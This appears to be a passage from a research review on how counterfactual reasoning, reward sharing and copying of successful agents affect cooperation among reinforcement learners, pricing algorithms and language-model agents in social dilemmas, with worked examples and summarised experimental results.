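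People who only read a story about someone playing the game responded differently. After a bad outcome, they imagined changes within that person's control, such as making a different decision. After a good outcome, they imagined changes outside that person's control, such as a different decision by the other player. So people can imagine the counterfactual that the models assume, but they seem to do so more readily for someone else's failure than for their own.

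In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a player who defects against a defector earns 0. Under counterfactual updating, the player compares this with the −1 it would have earned by cooperating and keeps defecting. Participants in Pighin, Byrne and Tentori's study would tend to imagine instead that the partner had cooperated, which would have earned them 3. Imagining this gives a player no reason to prefer either action in a single round, although it might encourage a player to try to influence a partner it will meet again.

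The alternatives people imagine after a choice may not guide their next one. Huck and colleagues' participants moved towards their best reply when the screen showed the payoffs of their other actions, and many continued to do so for hundreds of rounds. Friedman and colleagues' participants had no such display and never learned what their best reply was. People may therefore use counterfactual payoffs when they are shown them, but seldom work them out themselves.

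## Reinforcement learners: shared rewards, separate rewards and copied weights

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures success at its task. It then adjusts its *policy*, the probability of each action in each situation, to make actions followed by high rewards more likely. Like the participants in the black-box experiment, a basic reinforcement learner neither copies others nor works out what reward another action would have brought. Designers can add either ability, and the effect on cooperation depends largely on whose reward the agents use.

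### One reward for the whole team

Designers who want agents to work as a team often give them all the same reward. This removes the social dilemma, because no agent can gain at the others' expense. It also makes payoff-based imitation useless, because every agent earns the same. But an agent then cannot tell from the team's reward how much its own action contributed, which is known as the *credit assignment* problem.

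Suppose several robots deliver parcels in a warehouse, and the team's reward is the total number of parcels they deliver. One robot can deliver 2 parcels through a side corridor or 3 through the main corridor. In the main corridor it gets in the other robots' way, so they deliver 4 fewer.

| | Round 1: side corridor | Round 2: main corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels this robot delivers | 2 | 3 |
| Parcels the others deliver | 5 | 6 |
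| Team reward | 7 | 9 |
| Team reward if this robot had stayed idle | 5 | 10 |
| **Difference reward** | **2** | **−1** |

The team did better in round 2, but only because the other robots happened to have more parcels within reach. The *difference reward* corrects for this by subtracting from the team's reward what the team would have received if the robot had taken a default action, here staying idle, while the others acted as they did. It shows that the robot helped the team in round 1 and harmed it in round 2.

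Counterfactual updating can use the team's reward instead of the agent's own. In the public goods game with four players and a return factor of 2, contributing a dollar costs a player 50 cents but raises the group's total earnings by a dollar. A counterfactual learner therefore stops contributing if it is rewarded for its own earnings, and contributes if it is rewarded for the group's.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out that any action that improves an agent's difference reward also improves the team's reward, because the subtracted term does not depend on the agent's action. However, computing difference rewards usually requires a simulator and a separate simulation for each agent. The designer must also choose the default action, and the right choice is often unclear.

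### A baseline that reduces noise

COMA, a method developed by Foerster and colleagues, avoids both problems. It trains a *critic*, a neural network that estimates the team's future reward from the full situation and the actions of all agents. The agents use the critic only during training. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations.

COMA replaces the default action with an average over everything the agent might have done, weighted by the probabilities in its current policy. If Q is the critic's estimate, the agent's *advantage* is

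Q(its action, others' actions) − Σ [probability of alternative × Q(alternative, others' actions)].

The sum is the *counterfactual baseline*, and it includes the action the agent actually took. Suppose the robot in round 1 chooses the side corridor with probability 0.5, and the main corridor and staying idle with probability 0.25 each. The critic estimates team rewards of 7, 4 and 5 for these actions. The baseline is 5.75, so the advantages are 1.25, −1.75 and −0.75. Training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

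If the other robots deliver 20 more parcels for reasons unrelated to this robot, the three estimates rise to 27, 24 and 25 and the baseline rises to 25.75, but the advantages stay the same. Without a baseline, training would respond to the 20 extra parcels as if this robot had caused them. The error would average out only after many rounds.

The baseline also leaves the agent's goal unchanged. In this type of training, the average effect of a baseline b on the policy is

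Σ [probability of action × gradient of log probability × b] = b × gradient of (sum of all probabilities) = 0.

The result is zero because the probabilities always add up to one, so no change to the policy can raise all of them at once. This works only if b doesn't depend on the agent's action. The baseline meets this condition because it averages over the agent's own actions, even though it depends on what the others did. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that reinforcement learners often use baselines to reduce noise, and that COMA's also improves credit assignment by removing the other agents' estimated contribution.

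Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft. A separate agent controlled each unit and could see only as far as the unit's weapons could reach. The table gives the average percentage of battles won after training.

| Team | Critic sees only one agent's view | Shared critic, ordinary baseline | Shared critic, counterfactual baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56% | 83% | 87% |
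| 5 marines | 58% | 71% | 81% |
| 5 wraiths | 57% | 76% | 82% |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 19% | 39% | 47% |

The ordinary baseline is the average value of the situation, and does not hold the other agents' actions fixed. Replacing it with the counterfactual baseline raised the win rate by 4 to 10 percentage points. Sharing the critic made a bigger difference than changing the baseline in every battle. In the hardest battle, all the learning methods did worse than a hand-written rule in which units advance and attack one enemy at a time, which won 63 per cent of the time.

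Even a team with perfect credit assignment can fail to reach the best outcome. Foerster and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions, that COMA reaches a *local* optimum, where small changes to the policies no longer help. In the first section's stag hunt, two hunters who share their catch get 8 if both hunt stag, 6 if both hunt hare and 3 if they choose differently. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches alone lowers the team's reward from 6 to 3. Sharing still makes the better outcome easier to reach, because hunting stag becomes the better choice once the partner does so with a probability above 37.5 per cent, half the 75 per cent that separate rewards require.

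COMA's average is easy to calculate when an agent has a short list of actions, but not when it chooses from a continuous range, such as steering angles. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) returns to a default action for this case, but lets it change during training. The critic must be trained on enough examples of the default action to estimate its value, or the comparison will be wrong.

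### Separate rewards and regret

If each agent has its own reward, accurate counterfactuals can bring back the social dilemma. *Regret matching* is a simple example. After each round, an agent calculates its regret for each action, which is how much more it would have earned in total by always taking that action, given what the others did. It then chooses among the actions with positive regret in proportion to their regret, or at random if there are none.

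In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, so an agent's regret for not having always defected equals the number of times it has cooperated. Its regret for not having always cooperated is never positive. After an agent cooperates once, defection is the only action with positive regret from then on, so each player cooperates at most once.

Playing against tit-for-tat would make no difference, because regret matching uses the one-round counterfactual even in a repeated game.

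### Pricing algorithms that learn from untried prices

Counterfactual reasoning can protect customers when the agents are competing sellers. *The impact of artificial intelligence design on pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2024) compares "asynchronous" learning, in which an algorithm learns only from the price it charged, with "synchronous" learning, in which it also calculates what other prices would have earned.

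In the manuscript version, *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (2023), two firms sell the same product, which costs each of them 2 per unit. Customers buy one unit in total from the cheaper firm, or half a unit from each if the prices are equal, but they never pay more than 10. A monopolist would charge 10. In the Nash equilibria, both firms charge 2.03 or both charge 2.13.

Each algorithm keeps an estimate of the profit from each of 100 possible prices and charges the price with the highest estimate. Each time it learns the profit from a price, its new estimate for that price is 90 per cent of the old one plus 10 per cent of the latest profit. All the estimates start at random values between 10 and 20, which is more than any price can earn, so they fall as they are updated and the algorithm tries many prices.

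*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022), a shorter paper by the same economists, also reports results for an algorithm that can only approximate counterfactuals. It has no information on its rival's price or how much customers would buy at other prices, but it can use the fact that raising its price cannot increase its sales. The table summarises 100 simulations of each method.

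| Prices whose estimates the algorithm updates | Lowest final price | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the price it charged | 5.06 | 8.34 | 10.00 |
| Also others, when its sales show that an estimate is too high or too low | 2.03 | 2.13 | 3.84 |
| All prices, with exact counterfactual profits | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 |

When the firms' pricing algorithms learned from exact counterfactuals, prices fell to the competitive level in about 105 rounds. Without counterfactuals, prices took about 4,600 rounds to settle and ended far higher. The firms could not punish each other for price cuts, because their algorithms had no memory of past prices and gave no weight to future profits.

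Suppose both firms charge 8, split the market and earn 3 each. If one firm charged 7.90 instead, it would win all the customers and earn 5.90. An algorithm with exact counterfactuals calculates this and soon cuts its price. Its rival does the same, and the cuts continue until neither firm can earn more by undercutting the other.

An algorithm that learns only from the price it charged may have tried 7.90 earlier, when its rival was cheaper, and sold nothing. If its estimate for that price starts at 15, it falls below 3 after 16 rounds without a sale. The algorithm then charges 8, which earns it 3, and never tries 7.90 again, so it never corrects the outdated estimate.

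Both firms get stuck in this way if they happen to choose the same price when their estimates for all other prices are below what they now earn. This is more likely at a high price, because two firms that share the market earn 3 each at a price of 8 but only 0.50 each at a price of 3. In one simulation, the firms matched 22 times at a price of 8.89 before they stayed there.

Asker and colleagues prove that algorithms that ignore future profits can settle only in a Nash equilibrium if they learn from exact counterfactuals. Without counterfactuals, they can settle at any available price if their starting estimates vary enough. The proof does not depend on the details of demand.

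Random experiments with prices are a poor substitute for counterfactuals. The median price was 4.15 even when the algorithms experimented for 10,000 rounds and were still experimenting 40 per cent of the time at the end. A firm may try a lower price while its rival is also experimenting, so the result can mislead it.

In this market, prices ended above the competitive level less often when there were more firms. Without counterfactuals, this happened in all simulations with two firms, 72 per cent with three and 20 per cent with four. But when customers saw the firms' products as different, it still happened in 72 per cent of simulations with four firms and 61 per cent with six.

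### When future profits count

Exact counterfactuals no longer guarantee competitive prices if algorithms remember the last round's prices and value future profits. Asker and colleagues weighted the next round's profits at 95 per cent of current profits. The median price rose to 6.25 with exact counterfactuals, 7.50 with rough ones and 10 with none.

This is because the counterfactuals are exact only for the current round. To predict what would follow if it undercut its rival, an algorithm relies on old estimates of situations it may rarely have visited. If those estimates are low, undercutting looks unprofitable, much as it would if the rival had threatened to retaliate. With a third firm in the market, the median fell to 3.34 with exact counterfactuals but only to 9.17 without counterfactuals.

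Without counterfactuals, algorithms that remembered past prices but gave no weight to the future already reached a median price of 8.75, so retaliation is not the main reason for the high prices.

Firms may have little reason to adopt counterfactual learning. In the version without future profits, prices stay high only if both firms learn without counterfactuals. If either firm calculates them, both end up charging 2.13. A firm can therefore only lose by switching first, even though its algorithm would be better informed. In the human market experiments, players who saw what other actions would have earned also colluded less.

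The high prices also depended partly on the algorithms having trained together. Asker and colleagues trained algorithms that gave weight to future profits, then matched them with partners from other simulations. The average market price fell from 9.08 to about 4.7 for algorithms without counterfactuals, and from 3.91 to about 3.1 for those with exact counterfactuals. These averages cover the first 10,000 rounds with the new partner, without further learning. Results from long joint training may therefore overstate prices in a real market, where an algorithm faces unfamiliar rivals from the start.

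Some evidence comes from real markets. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Stations that adopted algorithmic pricing raised their margins only where their competitors had adopted it too. Asker and colleagues put the increase at up to 38 per cent, but note that Assad and colleagues had to infer which stations used algorithms.

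### Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma

The pricing algorithms without counterfactuals are simple versions of *Q-learning*. A Q-learner estimates the long-run value of each action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with probability ε it picks one at random.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, study two Q-learners without memory in a two-player public goods game. Each can put $2 into a pot that is multiplied by a return factor between 1 and 2. At a return factor of 1.8, both earn $3.60 if both contribute and $2 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player earns $1.80 and the other $3.80.

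Defecting always pays more, yet the Q-learners often cooperate. They go through a cycle:

1. While both cooperate, each occasionally tries defection and earns $3.80. Its estimate for defection slowly rises until it exceeds the one for cooperation.
2. One player starts to defect regularly, and the other soon follows. Now both earn $2, and their estimates for defection fall quickly because they defect in almost every round.
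3. Their estimates for cooperation hardly change, because they rarely cooperate. These still reflect what cooperation earned when the partner cooperated too, so both return to cooperating.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*. The players make similar errors at similar times, so they tend to change their actions together. Linked choices also helped people collude in the two-firm experiments, but those people matched each other deliberately.

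For players with identical starting estimates, Banchio and Mantegazza prove that cooperation can persist only if ε is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g),

where g is the return factor. The limit is 18 per cent for a return factor of 1.2 and 67 per cent for 1.8. Below it, some starting estimates still lead to permanent defection, while others lead to a state in which the players cooperate at least half the time. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) uses simulations to extend the analysis to players who explore at different rates.

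Coupling requires estimates that change at different speeds. Banchio and Mantegazza show that if an algorithm updates all its estimates equally fast, as it can when it calculates counterfactuals, it learns to avoid any action that is always worse than another, so in this game it learns to defect. This agrees with the results from the pricing simulations and regret matching, where counterfactuals also end cooperation that rests on mistaken estimates.

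### Q-learners with a memory

Bertrand and colleagues prove that Q-learners that remember the previous round can move from constant defection to *Pavlov*, a strategy that cooperates if both players did the same thing in the previous round and defects otherwise. Pavlov gives two players who use it a reason to cooperate, because if one defects, both defect in the next round before returning to cooperation.

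In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects in this way gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in the next round. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile if the player values the next round more than half as much as the current one.

In the proof for players that never explore, both start by always defecting, with high initial estimates for cooperation:

1. As they keep defecting, their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls. Eventually it drops below the estimate for cooperating, and they switch to cooperating in that situation.
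2. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two. Each defection leads to mutual defection, so the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls too.
3. Once this estimate drops below the one for cooperating, they continue to cooperate after mutual cooperation, and have reached Pavlov.

The initial estimates must lie within certain limits, or the process stops before reaching Pavlov. If the players explore a little and learn slowly enough, they still reach a cooperative strategy with high probability. In simulations, cooperation disappeared when the exploration rate ε was 20 per cent. Bertrand and colleagues also tested deep Q-learning, where a neural network replaces the table of estimates. The network first played against a random opponent, then against itself, and reached Pavlov after about 6,000 training steps.

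The proof's main limitation is that it assumes *self-play*, in which both players use the same set of estimates. Without exploration, they always act alike, so neither ever receives the high payoff for defecting alone. In effect, they compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection. A counterfactual learner that held its partner's last action fixed would immediately calculate a gain from defecting. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which separate learners also played mostly Pavlov, but kept switching between strategies. No proof yet exists for separate learners.

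### Rewards for influencing others

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) uses a counterfactual about another agent's action, whereas the earlier ones concerned rewards. An agent works out how its partner would have behaved if the agent itself had acted differently, and receives a bonus if the difference is large.

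The bonus is the gap between two probability distributions over the partner's next action. One is the distribution given what the agent actually did, and the other is the average over everything the agent might have done. Jaques and colleagues measure the gap by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when the distributions are the same. They add up the bonus over all the agents that could be influenced and combine it with the ordinary reward:

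total reward = α × own reward + β × influence.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to take either of two actions. Its partner cooperates with probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other, or 0.5 on average. The agent gets a bonus of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is about 0.37. If the partner ignored the agent's action, the bonus would be zero.

The bonus is 0.37 for both actions, so an agent receives as much reward for discouraging cooperation as for encouraging it. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence need not be cooperative, and that the outcome may depend on the task and the weight of the bonus. The bonus changes the agent's objective, unlike COMA's baseline.

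It nevertheless raised cooperation in both games tested. In *Cleanup*, agents collect apples, which stop growing if nobody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. Agents get no reward for cleaning. In *Harvest*, apples grow back only near other apples, so agents destroy the orchard if they pick everything quickly.

Agents with the bonus earned significantly more as a group than standard reinforcement learners in both games. They also earned more than agents that could see each other's actions but received no bonus. In one version of Cleanup, the agent with the bonus moved only when going after an apple, so the others could tell from its movements when apples were available, even outside their field of view.

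At first, calculating the bonus required access to the other agents' policies. In a later experiment, each agent learned to predict the others' actions from experience and used those predictions to calculate the bonus, which still raised the group's reward. Agents do not need to see each other's rewards either, so the method is practical for agents that train separately.

When agents could send messages, those that responded more to messages also tended to earn more (the correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest). Jaques and colleagues conclude that the messages contained useful information, because a listener is free to ignore them. They add that this may not hold for agents that meet only once, since an agent that sends false messages would then have no influence to lose.

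### Copying the weights of successful agents

Machine learning uses imitation in *population-based training*, a way to train many neural networks at once that Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (Li, Dalibard and colleagues, 2019) describes the method as periodically copying the weights of the best performers and mutating their training settings, such as how fast they learn. The weights are the numbers that determine a network's behaviour, so a network that receives them acquires everything the other has learned.

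This is imitation with mutation. It does not harm cooperation when each network works on its own task, such as translating text, because one network's score then does not affect another's. But when the networks play a social dilemma with each other, a network may score highly by exploiting others.

Wang, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2018) with 50 agents that played Cleanup and Harvest in random groups of five. Between games, agents could copy the weights of others with higher individual scores. In Cleanup, groups ended up with a total reward of zero because nobody cleaned the river. In Harvest, they earned about 400, which is what a group gets if everyone picks apples as fast as possible.

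Copying is probably not the only cause, because the agents also learned from their own rewards between copies, which favours selfish behaviour even without copying. Wang and colleagues did not report a comparison without copying. Spite is unlikely to explain much, because in a linear public goods game with these group and population sizes, imitation would favour contributing once the return factor exceeded 5.4, only slightly above the threshold of 5 for counterfactual updating.

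Wang and colleagues then gave agents a *reward network*, a small neural network that added an internal reward based on how much each player in the group had recently earned. An agent could therefore come to value others' success, or to dislike inequality. The reward networks also changed by copying and mutation. The results depended on who played with whom and on whose score decided which reward networks spread:

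| Groups | Reward network | Score that decided which reward networks spread | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | – | Very low |
| Random | One per agent | The agent's own | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Agents of similar cooperativeness | None | – | Very low |
| Agents of similar cooperativeness | One per agent | The agent's own | High |
| Random | One shared by the group | The group's total | High |

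Grouping similar agents protects cooperators much as clusters on a network do, but it was not enough without reward networks. Perhaps ordinary learning kept returning agents to selfish behaviour, and a reward network gave them a lasting incentive to cooperate. Grouping also requires a reliable measure of cooperativeness. In Cleanup, Wang and colleagues could count how often an agent had cleaned the river, but most tasks have no such measure.

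Sharing a reward network avoids this requirement. In each game, the five players had different policies but the same reward network. Policies still spread according to individual scores, while reward networks spread according to the group's total, as in selection between groups. A reward network that made players selfish could not spread by helping one player exploit the others, because the others used it too. Copying the most successful individuals was therefore compatible with altruism, provided that the group's success determined what those individuals found rewarding.

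The reward networks that spread differed between the games. In Cleanup, a simple network that made other agents' rewards rewarding in themselves was enough. Harvest seemed to need a more complex one, perhaps because an agent there also has to react when others take too many apples. Reward networks worked better and more reliably when they used agents' recent rewards rather than the rewards they expected. In both cases, the agents had perfect information about each other, which Wang and colleagues note is rarely available outside a simulation.

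## Populations of language-model agents that copy success

A language model is a neural network that has learned to produce text by predicting the next word in a large amount of human writing. A language-model agent uses such a model to choose its actions, and its behaviour is steered by a written instruction called the *prompt*. Copying a successful agent only requires copying its prompt or switching to the same model, whereas population-based training copies the agent's weights.

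AI can be imitative in three different ways:

- Users adopt the models and prompts that earned other users the most.
- Agents copy one another while they work on a task.
- Developers train models to reproduce human behaviour.

Users and agents are imitators, as the term is used here, if they copy whoever earns more. A model can reproduce human behaviour without comparing payoffs, so doing so does not by itself make it an imitator. Most of the evidence concerns users who copy set-ups.

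### Users who copy successful set-ups

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users whose AI assistants played social dilemmas for them. Each user had one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and one of two attitudes. The model had to write a strategy that was, for example, altruistic or prosocial if given a "Collective" prompt, and self-interested or opportunistic if given a "Selfish" one.

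The models described strategies in words and then translated them into program code, rather than choosing each action themselves. The code could respond to how many others had cooperated in earlier rounds. Willis and colleagues collected 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, 9,216 in all.

There were three games, each with 20 rounds:

- In the *public goods game*, players contribute 1 or keep it, and the return factor is 2.
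- In the *collective-risk game*, players also contribute 1 or keep it, and everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes.
- In the *common-pool game*, players harvest a stock that grows back. Intensive harvesting takes twice as much as restrained harvesting, and if everyone harvests intensively in the first round, nothing is left to grow back.

Each generation then had four steps:

1. Users played in random groups until everyone had taken part in four games. The groups had 4 members in one version and 64 in the other.
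2. Each user compared earnings with a random other user, and copied that user's model and attitude according to the Fermi rule with β = 1. Earnings were on a scale from 0 to 1, from the lowest a player could possibly earn to the highest.
3. Each user's model and attitude mutated with a probability of 0.25 per cent each.
4. Users whose model or attitude had changed received a random strategy of the new type. They did not copy the code, because people seldom know exactly what strategy someone else's assistant follows.

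The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, across 100 runs. Welfare is the group's total earnings, scaled so that 0 per cent is the lowest possible total and 100 per cent is the highest.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
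| Common pool | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

In the public goods game, the welfare figure equals the share of players who contribute. In groups of 4, players contributed 65 per cent of the time although only 40 per cent of users had a Collective prompt, so many players with Selfish strategies must have contributed too. In groups of 64, players contributed 4 per cent of the time although 11 per cent of users had a Collective prompt, so most players with Collective strategies must have stopped contributing.

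The 23 per cent in the collective-risk game is no better than if everyone had defected. A group of 64 in which nobody contributes scores 24 per cent on this scale, because the worst outcome is falling one contribution short of the threshold.

Willis and colleagues conclude that if users simply imitate success, large groups will tend to end up with poor outcomes. They tried weaker selection (β = 0.25) and stronger selection (β = 4). Stronger selection generally left fewer Collective users, and large groups remained at greater risk.

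### Was copying the cause?

The larger groups also weakened the incentive to contribute. The return factor in the public goods game stayed at 2, so a contributor's own return on each unit fell from 0.5 to 0.03. A counterfactual learner that considered one round at a time would defect at both group sizes, and would have more reason to do so in the larger group. The study did not include such learners, so it does not show that imitation did worse than another rule would have.

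In the public goods game, the two rules would probably have led to similar results, because spite has little effect when there are 512 users to copy from. If users either always contributed or never did, the earlier formula for role models from other groups would give imitators a payoff gap of −0.503 in groups of 4 and −0.973 in groups of 64, compared with −0.500 and −0.969 for counterfactual learners.

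The strategies in the study could respond to each other, which makes group size more important. In a group of 4, a player loses a net 0.5 by contributing and gains 0.5 from each contribution by someone else, so it breaks even if its contribution leads the others to make one extra contribution in later rounds. In a group of 64, the player loses 0.97 and gains only 0.03 from each contribution by someone else, so it would need 31 extra contributions. Reciprocity can therefore make cooperation worthwhile in the small group but hardly ever in the large one, whichever rule the users follow.

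Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. By chance, some groups of 4 consist entirely of Collective users, and their high earnings may lead others to copy them. Such groups raise the average earnings of Collective users, but lucky groupings do not seem essential. When users played 16 games per generation instead of 4, which evens out the luck, welfare in the groups of 4 was almost the same, at 63, 57 and 90 per cent.

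Large groups also did worse in tests without copying. Willis and colleagues combined Collective and Selfish strategies from a single model in fixed proportions. In the collective-risk game, groups with a Selfish majority did worse the larger they were. In the common-pool game, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of 4 whatever the mix, but in groups of 64 they reached only half the possible welfare even when all were Collective.

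To isolate the effect of copying, one could run the same simulation with users who work out what the other attitude would have earned them in the same groups. One could also raise the return factor to 32 in groups of 64, to keep a contributor's own return at 0.5.

### Copying after games between pairs

Copying success can favour cooperation when agents play in pairs. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a population of 12 agents, these attitudes spread by the Moran process according to what they earned in the games, until all agents had the same one.

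When the population started with four agents of each attitude, the cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt style, and the neutral attitude did in the other two. The aggressive attitude took over in 2 to 27 per cent of runs, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance.

Cooperation did less well when eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and a tenth of all actions flipped at random. The aggressive attitude won in 52 to 77 per cent of these runs. But with that starting mix it would win 67 per cent of the time by chance, so selection did not consistently help or hurt it.

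Zúñiga Bolívar notes the apparent conflict with Willis and colleagues but does not resolve it. A likely reason is that the games differ. In a pair, a player can stop cooperating with a defector without harming anyone else, whereas in a group of 64, a player who stops contributing harms all the others equally. In the two studies' results for GPT-5.4 Mini, its cooperative strategies won most often in pairs, but 65 per cent of users in the large public goods groups ended up with its Selfish strategies.

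Additional rules can change which behaviour succeeds. *CoopEval* (2026) starts with a mixture of different models and lets those that earn more spread according to the replicator equation. When the agents could use mechanisms that support cooperation, such as contracts, this selection raised the frequency of cooperative outcomes to 90–100 per cent.

None of these experiments used the flagship models of late 2026. More capable models might write better cooperative strategies, but also better exploitative ones. When Zúñiga Bolívar had models criticise and rewrite their own strategies, the earnings of aggressive strategies rose relative to those of cooperative ones for all four models.

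### Selection or a bias in rewriting

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which agents could learn from successful predecessors. Twelve agents played a *donor game*, in which one player gives up some of its resources and its partner receives twice that amount. Partners never met again, but donors could see how generous the recipient had been in its last donation and how the agent that received that donation had behaved before.

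After 12 rounds, the six agents with the most resources survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and wrote their own versions. Vallinder and Hughes ran this cycle for 10 generations, five times with each model. Strategies therefore spread in written form, and agents learned from the same small population in which they then played.

On average, resources grew over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and declined slightly with GPT-4o. Even with Claude, cooperation took hold in only three of the five runs. Agents in those three runs donated 50 to 54 per cent of their resources in the first generation, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest there may be a tipping point, though five runs are too few to locate one.

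These trends could come from the way new agents modify the strategies they read, rather than from selection. A model may tend to make any strategy more generous or less generous. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Their design could not separate this *mutation bias* from the effect of copying success.

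*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) added the missing control. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds and differed only in their prompts. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, and the other charged them 1 for each *token* (a word or part of a word) they produced.

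When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. The control condition had no money. Two random agents left each round, and the new agents' prompts came from randomly chosen agents. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per task, first round | Tokens per task, last round |
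|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the control condition, which had rewriting but no selection, accuracy rose 29 points, about half the 57-point rise in the market with fines. The control's rise was not statistically significant with ten runs, but without the control, one would credit all 57 points to selection. Compared with the control, final accuracy was significantly higher in the market with fines and significantly lower in the market with token charges.

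The token market shows that copying success can spread a trait that nobody rewards. Agents that worked through a problem step by step used more tokens and were right more often. Selection favoured prompts that suppressed this reasoning, so it also favoured wrong answers. The agents did not know about the payments and received no feedback, so they could not have planned this outcome.

The agents in this market interacted only through copied prompts, so the experiment tests selection rather than cooperation. A similar control in a social dilemma would show how much of a rise or fall in cooperation comes from copying successful agents.

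### Individual scores or group scores

Developers already select prompts in this way on purpose. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes methods that treat prompts as genes, keep those that score well, and have a language model merge and vary them. If agents depend on each other, it matters whether prompts are selected by individual or group scores. In reinforcement-learning experiments by Wang and colleagues, selecting reward networks by the group's total reward made altruism possible. No published experiment seems to compare evolving prompts by individual scores with evolving them by group scores.

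*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) finds that agents cooperate more when they interact repeatedly within groups and the groups also compete with each other than when only one of these conditions holds. It does not compare ways of choosing which prompts spread.

In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network, while their prompts spread and mutated over 100 generations. Cooperation survived in the long run on every network, but it fluctuated widely when every agent was connected to every other and when all were connected through a single hub. On most other networks, agents that cooperated more tended to be fitter. This agrees with the earlier models in which clusters protect cooperators, since cooperators cannot form separate clusters when all agents are neighbours.

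### Agents that learn from each other during a task

In the experiments so far, agents kept their set-up or strategy while they played, and copying took place between games. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) instead studied agents that learn from one another while they share a fishery. Each agent decides how hard to fish and may pay to punish others. The agents do not know the formula that links their effort to their catch.

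The agents have two ways to learn from each other. In *social learning*, an agent reads a description of what some others did and how they fared, and may adjust its behaviour. In *norm formation*, agents propose rules for the whole group and vote on them. Gupta and colleagues removed each in turn for three models. A run ended after 50 rounds, or earlier if the fish ran out or an agent starved.

| What the agents could do | Average rounds survived |
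|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Social learning only | 17.6 |
| Voting only | 27.1 |
| Both | About 23.0 |

The last figure follows from the average of 21.0 over all four conditions. Voting helped much more than social learning, and agents that could only vote survived longer on average than those that could do both. Agents that started with selfish norms survived an average of 38.2 rounds with voting alone. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents may imitate short-term winners, who in a fishery are often those who overfish.

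This is weaker evidence about imitation than the name "social learning" suggests. The agents read about others' results and could draw any conclusion from them, including that a successful agent was doing harm, whereas imitators in the models copy a strategy by a fixed rule. Survival is an imperfect measure of cooperation, because a run also ended when an agent starved from fishing too little.

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) used an explicit copying rule. Eight agents running on Llama 3 70B ate in two groups of four, and each group split its bill equally. Agents cooperated by ordering the cheap meal and defected by ordering the expensive one. After each meal, they could punish one another. Each agent then compared its payoff with that of a random agent from either group and copied that agent's strategy with a probability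 given by the Fermi rule (β = 1).

When the experimenters did not specify how much punishment reduced payoffs, the population came to consist of agents that defected until they were punished. When punishment reduced the punisher's payoff by 1 and the target's by 3 or 6, strategies that punished defectors took over instead. Copying success therefore spread cooperation once punishment had made defection less profitable.

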